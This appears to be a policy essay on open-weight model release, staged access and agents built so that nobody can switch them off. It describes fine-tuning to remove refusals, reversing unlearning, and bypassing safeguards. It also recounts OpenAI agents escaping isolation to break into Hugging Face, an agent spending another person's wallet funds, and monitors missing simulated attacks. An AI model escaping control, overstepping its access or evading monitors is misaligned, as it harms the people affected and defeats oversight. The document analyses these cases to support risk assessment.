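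Tse and colleagues conclude that whether a model is acceptable to release can depend on how strong a society's defences are, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A developer can't restrict downloads to countries with strong defences, so it has to consider the weakest defences in the places where the model is likely to be used.

### gpt-oss: trying to make a model dangerous

OpenAI planned to release the weights of gpt-oss in July 2025. A few days before the planned date, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release to allow more safety tests, noting that nobody could withdraw the weights afterwards. OpenAI released them on 5 August.

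*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, as dangerous as possible. The researchers imitated an attacker with expert staff, specialist data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who could retrain the model extensively but couldn't build a similar one from scratch.

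They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainers want. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory protocols with mistakes that another model had inserted. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

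The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than human experts. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level. A model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the retrained model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model.

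The model retrained for hacking was no better than o3 on any test, and no model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early. Better software around the model might fix some of these problems, so the hacking result is likely to go out of date sooner than a finding that the model lacks specialist knowledge.

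Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to biological risk but would not substantially advance what people could already do. They probably overstated its lead over rival open models, erring on the side of caution, because they hadn't retrained those models or given them the same tools. But they may have understated the danger in other ways, because their training data was limited and they didn't try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data.

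OpenAI also let outsiders criticise the method before release. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR's table lists eight. METR paid particular attention to the protocol test, because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests that METR considered. At METR's request, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on material closer to the protocol test, which made the model's continued failure on the test more convincing.

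METR also asked what scores would put a model in the High category. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check how OpenAI tested the model but not how it got from the scores to its verdict. The review was also limited because OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The evidence was still much stronger than it has been for most open releases.

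### Inkling: testing a model behind the frontier

Thinking Machines had an easier decision with Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, because people could already download models that were at least as capable in dangerous fields. The company mainly had to find out whether releasing its models would add to the existing risk. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

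The developer tested the models in three ways. Its own staff tested what the models knew about weapons and hacking, whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings, and how they responded to a wide range of harmful requests, including text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations with early access ran the second set of tests. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, and FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the models knew they were being tested. None of the four found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open models.

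Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. The models remained comparable to existing open models. This was a weaker test than OpenAI's, because the company describes training the models only to comply, not to become better at biology or hacking. It shows what someone could get by removing the refusals, but not how much more capable a well-funded team could make the models. That may be enough for a model behind the frontier, since such a team could start from a stronger model instead, but it would not be enough for a model that led the field. The company also published its conclusions without the scores.

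### How few developers run these tests

Most developers do less than either company. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review for RAND, that existing tests mostly suit closed models and overlook risks specific to open ones. They propose a numbered set of approaches for open models and check 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against it. Only one family met the first four, and most met none.

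Adversarial fine-tuning is a clear example of the gap. In a text that predates Inkling, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still describes the practice as uncommon. Some developers may run these tests without publishing the results, but outsiders can't rely on that.

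A company that can afford to train a leading model can afford the few hundred dollars it takes to remove the refusals and run its tests again, so cost doesn't explain why developers omit at least the basic version. The norm may be changing, including in China. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, say worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning are necessary before releasing weights.

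### The trouble with marginal risk

OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied heavily on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that this is the right way to judge openness. This standard is fair to developers who release later. If a model is already on thousands of computers, stopping a second company from publishing an equally capable one denies users a choice and barely hinders attackers.

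Two models with equal scores can still differ in risk if one is much cheaper to run. On hacking tasks that both could solve reliably, AISI paid $12.50 per task for the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with the cheaper model. A comparison of marginal risk should therefore include price and ease of use.

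A larger problem is that small increases add up. Suppose developers regard a lead of 3 points over the best downloadable model as negligible, and a model 30 points above today's best would let novices build a weapon. Ten releases could reach that level without any failing the test. If a new model took the lead every two months, that would take 20 months. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

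The hacking ability of open models, which is the baseline for a marginal-risk test, has risen quickly. In August 2025 gpt-oss could not complete an attack on any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints. By July 2026 AISI had tested GLM-5.2, an open model that completed about 11 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company. The whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model Kimi K3 then outperformed GLM-5.2 in tests by the UK and US government institutes, according to The Decoder. These tests used different tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable. But a new model that only matches Kimi K3 would now pass a marginal-risk test, even though its hacking ability would have been a large jump in 2025.

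Developers could measure each release against a baseline fixed on a certain date. If the limit were 9 points above that baseline and each release added 3, the fourth release would fail. But its developer could fairly object that the model was barely more dangerous than the third one, which everyone already had. A cumulative limit is therefore hardest to defend when it first blocks a release, though it would be easier to defend if developers had agreed on it before anyone came close to it.

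A marginal-risk test cannot determine whether the first developer to reach a new level of capability should publish its model's weights. It can show that the release would add a lot of risk, but not how much is too much. It also understates the harm of the first release, because every later developer can cite that release as the baseline.

People can sometimes trick closed models into helping with harmful tasks, and Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker could get that way. But an attacker gets less from a closed model than from a downloaded copy of a model of similar ability, because the company hosting the closed model can notice the tricks and ban the user. If the developer counted closed models in full as help already available to attackers, an open model a few months behind them would always pass, however dangerous both had become.

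Whoever releases first therefore needs an absolute limit on risk. Tse and colleagues propose three zones: full release if the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning, restricted or gradual release if the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, and no release if the model crosses a red line. They want lower limits for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's developer can still intervene. They acknowledge that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open models.

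### Safeguards that survive retraining

Developers could release more capable models safely if they could make dangerous abilities hard to restore. One approach, training the finished model to resist tampering or "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, has worked poorly so far. Tse and colleagues report that unlearning tends to hide knowledge instead of removing it, and that researchers have recovered it by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Casper and colleagues add that even if a model withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps, running them may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" is therefore of little use unless it includes how much it would cost to defeat that resistance.

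A more promising approach is to remove hazardous material before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the resulting model was over ten times more resistant to learning the missing abilities through fine-tuning than models with safeguards added after training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

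OpenAI had much less success with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology sources. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same reduction in biology text. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the effectiveness of filtering depends heavily on how developers do it. Halving the amount of text that contains a fact may achieve little if the model can learn the fact from what remains.

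Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Thinking Machines suggests that biology is a good candidate because much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific experimental findings that a model can't easily infer. Hacking knowledge is harder to remove because attackers and defenders use largely the same skills. Casper and colleagues found little evidence that filtering prevents simpler tendencies, such as producing abusive text.

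A model can use information that was filtered out of its training data if a user supplies the documents or connects the model to a search engine. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test the model with the missing material restored, both through fine-tuning and through search. Testing only what the model remembers would miss what someone could do with it once they supplied that material.

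### The dispute over open weights in 2026

Technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed it, including Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI and Google, which both sell access to closed models. The letter accepts that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, that many independent researchers will find flaws that one company would miss, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favours protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

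Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure and that rules penalising them in the United States would hand leadership to other countries. On this view, anyone who wants to restrict a release should first have good evidence that the release would do harm. A restriction may leave a small company or a university with no affordable substitute for the model, and it may be hard to repeal even if the fear behind it was mistaken.

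Waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor rule for releasing model weights, because a release can't be reversed and evidence from a model's first serious misuse would come too late to withhold that model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, instead put the burden of proof on the developer and would allow open release only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They propose tiers of access between closed and open, so that a developer without such evidence can still share a model with some users. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that a single serious misuse could end openness, so supporters of open weights also have a reason to be careful.

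Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied to the letter within days. Anthropic sells closed models, and some people had accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied that it had ever called for one and said that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and a crackdown on companies that train models on a rival's outputs on an industrial scale.

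Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where an attacker might quickly make a dangerous virus while a defence would take years. The answer may well differ between fields. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that fast. The letter's analogy with open-source software is therefore stronger for hacking than for biology, and a developer should assess the two separately.

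Mandatory testing would also need a pass mark, and Amodei doesn't propose one in his reply. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The US government started a voluntary safety review for AI models, but it apparently leaves out open-weight ones, MacCarthy reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). If so, the review omits the models whose developers can't correct a mistake after release.

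## Opening models in stages, and trying to take them back

Tests before release can't show everything people will do with a model, so some developers widen access gradually and watch what happens at each step. Others have published a model's weights, found something wrong and tried to withdraw them.

### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, so it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI settled on a "staged release" only in May, when it published a version with 355 million parameters. A version with 774 million followed in August and the full 1.5 billion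 in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the time between releases allowed it to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

Between releases, OpenAI looked for misuse of the versions already public. It also let four partner research groups study the full model. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's text, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it, and the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan to release the full model.

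Readers in the Cornell study gave the three larger versions of GPT-2 credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to go ahead. It was judging marginal risk against its own previous release. The score rose by 0.19 from that release, but by 0.84 from the May version.

Other findings were less reassuring. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. If the detector also mislabelled 5% of human writing, and one article in 100 was machine-written, then out of 10,000 articles it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones. About five in six of the flagged articles would be human-written.

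By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done so. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat. Because people ran GPT-2 privately, the lack of strong evidence was a weaker sign that no misuse had occurred than it would have been for a hosted model.

Critics mostly argued that withholding the model achieved little. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it noted that nobody had yet published a full-size model. Later that month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published one in *OpenGPT-2*, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models are the best tools for detecting their own text. Chip Huyen, an engineer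 at Nvidia, also thought GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for a staged release to help much, but saw value in the precedent. Some developers followed it, including the Allen Institute for AI, which held back the larger versions of its model Grover.

OpenAI's releases were not premature, since each followed several months of study and the company had said what might stop the next one. It may have been more cautious than necessary, but this delayed public access to a full-size model by only about six months.

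The method had two weaknesses that matter more for today's models. The small versions couldn't reveal a danger that appears only in a more capable model. Each step was also irreversible, so if the August version had caused serious harm, OpenAI could have cancelled the November release but could not have taken back the August one.

### From model sizes to kinds of access

The term "staged release" has since changed meaning. According to *Staged release*, a forum essay, it now usually refers to hosted models, which a developer might first offer to a few users, or without features such as fine-tuning. The developer can reverse these steps. The essay argues that they probably matter little when each model is only slightly better than the last and the developer tests and monitors it well. But it also says that no laboratory yet does all of this well, and that staging will probably matter more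 once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse.

In 2026, Thinking Machines proposed a series of steps that could lead from a closed model to open weights. The table shows what a developer could learn from each step and which controls the developer would keep.

| Step | What the developer can learn | Controls that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Early use by defenders | Which weaknesses the model finds, and how fast people repair them | All: monitoring, changing the model, cutting off access |
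| Fine-tuning by vetted defenders | What further training adds, for defence or harm | The same, though users can push the model further |
| Access to the model's internals for vetted researchers | How safeguards fail, and what the model can do without them | All, if researchers use the developer's machines; little beyond a contract if they hold a copy |
| Monitored access for the public | How large numbers of strangers misuse the model | Monitoring, filters, bans and rollback |
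| Open weights | Only what users of the copies make public | None over existing copies |

The middle steps have practical uses beyond testing. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. Researchers examining the internals of open models found that a model's refusal may depend on little more than the first few words of its answer. A developer could learn this about its own model before publishing it.

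Casper and colleagues discuss some technical compromises that would give slightly less access than open weights. A developer could publish most of a model but keep a few layers on its own servers, so that nobody could run the whole model without the developer. However, attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, and researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes as the hidden share grows. A developer could also publish the model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2 had.

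### What evidence should move a model up

Thinking Machines stresses that its steps need not end in open weights, and that a developer should widen access only when the evidence supports it. But it doesn't say what evidence is enough, how to allow for uncertainty, which changes should halt progress, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It has promised a more detailed framework. Until a developer answers these questions, outsiders can't tell whether its decisions to widen access are based on the evidence or on a release schedule.

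Monitored access is an imperfect test of how people would misuse open weights, because those planning serious harm have good reason to avoid a service that records their requests. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer preparing for open release would usually leave fine-tuning data unrestricted to observe more realistic misuse. That should reveal careless and impulsive misusers, but someone who expects to download the weights in three months can avoid detection by waiting.

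Even if a developer detects no serious misuse among a million monitored users, many serious misusers could still obtain the model once its weights are open. By the 3/n rule used earlier for contracts, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about three detectable cases per million. If its monitors catch only one case in ten, the true rate could be 30 per million. Ten million downloads could then include 300 by serious misusers, even if open weights attracted them at no higher rate than the monitored service did. A developer can estimate its detection rate by paying testers to attempt misuse and counting how many it catches.

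Before each stage, the developer should therefore write down which findings would stop the next one and who will decide whether those findings have occurred. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly because auditors might fear losing access if they reported unflattering results. Such a board could also judge whether a developer has met its conditions for moving to the next stage.

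### Project Glasswing: letting defenders go first

Anthropic tried the first step on a large scale in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. It withheld the model from the public because, it said, no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a hosted model of the same class with added safeguards.

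Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. This is the clearest public evidence that the head start helped, because Mozilla fixed the flaws before a model of this class was generally available.

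Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain these projects, and they had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

The gap between reported flaws and repairs then widened, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software and 217 repairs. In the previous two months, it had added nearly 12,000 possible flaws and only 15 repairs. About 1,650 entries were duplicates. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. Attackers could also be finding some of these flaws.

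These figures understate what the project achieved. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can't measure the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco privately repair in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws by October, many more than the public record shows. But outsiders can't check that figure in detail. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details.

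There is no comparable evidence that the head start prevented attacks. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It concludes that the danger was exaggerated, but a successful head start would also leave few flaws for attackers to exploit. Separating these explanations would require comparing attacks on software inside the project with attacks on similar software outside it.

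For a developer considering open weights, the slow pace of repairs matters more than the number of flaws found. People who find a software flaw usually give the program's owner 90 days to fix it before making it public, so even a flaw reported on Glasswing's first day was still within that period when Fable 5 came out. Anthropic could accept this because it still controlled both models. A developer about to publish weights would need to wait until users had installed most of the repairs. Anthropic has since said it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

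### WizardLM-2: withdrawn within hours

In mid-April 2024 a Microsoft research group based in Beijing published the weights of WizardLM-2, a language model. According to a report by The Information quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*, Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board must approve models before release, after checking whether they can produce material such as violent or disturbing content. The group had skipped a toxicity test, and Microsoft removed the files within hours. The group apologised, saying it hadn't released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process.

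404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it. Its licence also lets anyone copy and redistribute it. One such copy, Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, shows 9,808 downloads in a month. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* listing connects users to companies hosting the model. The last of those companies stopped offering it on 18 November 2026, more than two and a half years after the withdrawal, by which time much better models were available.

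The skipped test would probably not have stopped the release. OctoAI, which hosted WizardLM-2, had the testing firm Vijil check it for insults, threats, sexual content and similar output. It scored 98.33 out of 100, compared with 89.46 for the model it was built on, which anyone could already download. But OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and Vijil's test didn't cover weapons or hacking.

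The release was still premature, since Microsoft's own rules required evidence that nobody had yet gathered. The later score shows that the group was lucky, and the mistake did little harm because the stakes were low. Microsoft could have prevented the mistake with the equivalent of a multisig, by requiring a credential held by the safety board to publish. Forgetting the test would then have delayed the release by a few days.

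### Stable Diffusion 1.5: a fault in the training data

In 2022, Stability AI planned to open its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, starting with a hosted version. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked 12 days later, which made the hosted stage useless as a safeguard. The leak was accidental, but Runway, a company that had helped develop the model, deliberately published version 1.5 in October 2022.

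The developers had trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of images that software had collected from the web. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B linked to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The organisation behind the list took it offline. Runway removed version 1.5 of the model from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people had copies and continued to share them.

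Removing the list did not change models already trained on it. An image model can also produce abuse imagery without such pictures in its training data, by combining what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult pornography. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Their finding covers these models as a group, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from version 1.5.

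The release was premature even though the Stanford finding came 14 months after it. Researchers had warned in 2021 that an earlier LAION collection contained explicit images, including depictions of rape. Software that compares images with databases of known abuse material had existed for years, so the developers could have had the training images checked before release. They could also have foreseen that people would retrain an image generator to make sexual images, and a hosted version would have let them block requests for them.

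Withholding only version 1.5 would have prevented less harm than these failures suggest, because people already had earlier versions of Stable Diffusion. The most important decision was whether to publicly release the weights of the first version. By October, a developer could still have withheld a better model, but could no longer have kept this kind of tool out of circulation.

### What a delay costs

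Delaying a release also delays its benefits, which a developer should count even if it can't measure them well. People used the smaller versions of GPT-2 to complete code, correct grammar and develop question-answering tools for medicine, and the feared misuse had not appeared by the time of the full release. Many people also used Stable Diffusion for harmless art and research.

The benefits lost by delaying the two premature releases would have been small. Microsoft's group needed only a few days for its test. Checking Stable Diffusion's training images would have taken longer, but people who only wanted to make pictures could have kept using the hosted version meanwhile.

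A rival's plans can limit how long it is worth waiting. If a comparable model will be freely available in six months, the last two months of an eight-month trial can't keep the capability out of circulation, though they can still reveal faults specific to the developer's own model. GPT-2's developers faced this situation. A developer that expects a rival to publish should look for evidence, such as a working replication or an announced date. Otherwise, every laboratory can cite the others as its reason for going first.

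## Launching agents that nobody can switch off

A developer who launches an agent that nobody can switch off leaves the model to decide what it does, whereas publishing a model's weights lets other people decide how to use it. The agent may go on posting and making payments for months, and nobody can correct it if it starts doing harm. This is harder to justify than deleting a smart contract's admin key, because a language model, unlike fixed code, can respond to a new situation in ways that never appeared in testing.

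### Three agents and what their developers kept

In 2024 a team from Nous Research and two partner groups launched TEE_HEE, an agent with its own X account and Ethereum wallet. It posted every 30 minutes. The team wanted to prove that no human was writing the posts, so they ran the agent's program in a secure enclave, which set new passwords that the developers never saw.

The developers gave up the power to post as the agent, delete its posts or alter its program, but they kept two ways to intervene. After seven days the enclave would release the account passwords to them, and until then they could unplug the single machine the enclave ran on. Only the enclave held the passwords, so unplugging the machine early might have prevented their release and left the accounts permanently out of reach. The planned release covered only the accounts, so any money in the agent's wallet might have stayed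 there.

Costanza, a 2026 agent that gives money to charity, appears to go further, since its creator says he cannot turn it off. It can take only a few kinds of action and depends on paid volunteers to run it. At launch, its creator could still approve new hardware. Whoever holds that power may be able to let the agent lapse by approving no replacements as machines wear out, or might gain influence over it by approving a machine they secretly control.

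Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, describes a third agent, which runs on a test version of the Solana blockchain. It is a neural network with 416 weights, far too small to use language. Contracts on the blockchain check every step it takes, and on 2 August 2026 Suzuki permanently gave up the power to change them. But the operator can still halt the agent by stopping the computer that runs it, or take it over by copying its key.

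| Agent | What the developer gave up | What the developer kept | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE_HEE | Posting as the agent, deleting its posts, changing its program | The plug, and the account passwords after seven days | X, or the service that supplied its model |
| Costanza | Switching it off, by its creator's account | Approving new hardware, at launch | The volunteers, if all of them quit |
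| Suzuki's agent | Changing the rules that its steps must follow | The computer that runs it, its key, and the key that signs its inputs | The operators of the blockchain, if they halted it |

### Testing the word "unstoppable"

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a research survey, uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that cannot be shut down. On the evidence above, none of the three clearly qualifies, because each relies on things other people supply.

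All of these agents need hardware. Suzuki's agent ran for 2.36 days, and in that time the host computer had to resume it twice. An agent like this can stop simply because nobody restarts it. Costanza relies on several volunteers, so losing one may make no difference. But if their pay falls below the cost of running the agent, they could all quit for the same reason, without agreeing to shut it down.

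TEE_HEE also depended on someone else's model. The enclave protected the passwords and the program, but the text of every post came from a model outside it, which the program reached through OpenRouter. The developers trusted OpenRouter to run the right model, but it could have refused the requests or answered them with a different one.

Money is a less certain limit on these agents. In Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself*, a developer in Poland describes giving an agent a server and 21.50 USDC and telling it to cover its own costs. A month later it had 22.61 USDC. The server cost about $10 a day, so the agent earned roughly 0.4% of what it needed. Its work was good, but it couldn't find customers. It entered 50 competitions for paid tasks, had no entry rejected, and won two, one of them against 128 people. But *Self-Sovereign Agent* cites another agent that published more than 2,000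 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which would have paid for that server almost three times over. An agent with admirers may not need to earn anything, because anyone can send money to its wallet.

Banks can refuse to deal with an agent. McKay (2026) reports in *After Muse Launch, U.S. Banks Are Saying Hell No to AI Agents* that the brokerage Charles Schwab blocks Meta's Muse agent from moving its clients' money. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that neither the firm nor the client could control the agent. He receives a weekly count of the agents Schwab has detected and turned away. The count, which had not yet reached the hundreds, excludes any agents that got through undetected. An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet can avoid banks altogether. The issuers of dollar tokens such as USDC and Tether can freeze them, as Marino and Juels point out, but nobody can freeze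 ether.

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an agent that can rent servers and copy itself persists if it creates copies faster than others can remove them. Suppose there are 100 copies and defenders remove 20% of them each day. If the copies add 15% to their number each day, about 21 will be left after 30 days. If they add 25%, there will be more than 430. A developer who launches an agent on one machine and plans to stop it by unplugging that machine should therefore make sure the agent can't rent another.

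Buyers of agent-related tokens have particular reason to check claims that an agent is autonomous, because a project's owners can profit from those claims whether or not they are true. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* describes research covering more than 1,900 projects. Most of the platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded on their own, although the tokens were together worth more than $3 billion.

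### How often agents have needed correcting

Nobody has published a count of the agents that run without trouble, so the share that eventually needs correcting is unknown. But the incidents of 2026 show what developers and outsiders had to do when something went wrong.

The most serious incident began during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took another four days to trace it to its own agents. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that the agents never copied their weights to other computers. Someone at OpenAI could therefore still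 have cut the power if everything else had failed.

OpenAI then overhauled its emergency procedures, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. An AI monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The procedure works only if the monitor can read the agent's reasoning and staff can stop the agent. A developer who seals an agent in an enclave and gives up the off switch may lose both abilities.

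*OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds* (Jones, 2026) describes a smaller case. An OpenAI research model ran out of funds, found publicly exposed recovery phrases, and used them to spend coins from another person's wallet. The coins had no real value because they were on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. On the main network, the model would have taken real money, and nobody could have reversed the payment.

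Both cases come from research, so they are weak evidence about how often agents fail after a public launch. Claude Fable 5 is a better example of a correction after release, although it is a general-purpose model rather than a single agent. Three days after its release in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using it, citing a method of bypassing its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It then trained a filter that blocked the method and restored access worldwide on 1 July.

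Anthropic objected that the weakness was narrow and already known, and the government never published its order. People who want agents that no one can stop could therefore cite the same episode as an example of the pressure they want to avoid. But if the weakness had been serious, a developer that had given up control could not have added the filter.

Perez also analysed a broader collection of harmful AI incidents, using two language models from different laboratories to classify them independently. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. When someone could in principle have stopped an agent but didn't, they usually lacked the technical means. For economic and informational harms, there was usually no legal authority or institution to act. The collection contains only cases in which something went wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents go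 wrong, but it does suggest that they are already hard to stop even when no one has deliberately removed the off switch.

### What evidence could justify a launch

A team can prove that a contract never pays out more than it holds, because both the rule and the code are exact. Nobody has an equally exact rule for "does not deceive people", or a way to prove how a large language model will answer every possible message. Juels, who co-edited the survey on crypto and AI, says in an announcement from the University of Bern's CRYPTO group (2026) that "no one fully understands or can fully trust the models" behind AI.

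Cryptography can't fill this gap. Suzuki's contracts verify at each step that the agent is still running the network it started with. This lets an observer rule out a secret replacement but, as Suzuki acknowledges, doesn't show whether the network behaves well.

Trial runs help, but short ones establish very little. TEE_HEE was due to make 336 posts in its first seven days. If all of them had been harmless, the 3/n rule used earlier for contracts would have ruled out only harmful-post rates above about 0.9%. At that rate, the agent could have published more than 150 harmful posts in a year. This estimate also assumes that later conditions resemble the trial, which is unlikely once strangers learn that the agent controls money and try to manipulate it.

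If an agent uses a hosted model, the provider may also retire that model, and the agent will then stop working or switch to one that nobody has tested in this role. A developer can avoid this by sealing a fixed copy of a model inside the agent, but then can't repair weaknesses discovered later.

Automatic monitoring is not yet reliable enough to replace a developer. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that 20 of them escaped detection in all ten trials and only eight were caught in all ten. The attacks were deliberately difficult, and a company can improve a monitor that fails, but not if it has given up the ability to change the monitor along with the agent.

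The most convincing evidence of safety would concern the limits on what the model can do. A developer can write those limits as ordinary code, have reviewers check it, and prove that it enforces the main rules. The developer should then assume that the model will do the worst thing the code allows, and ask whether that would be tolerable.

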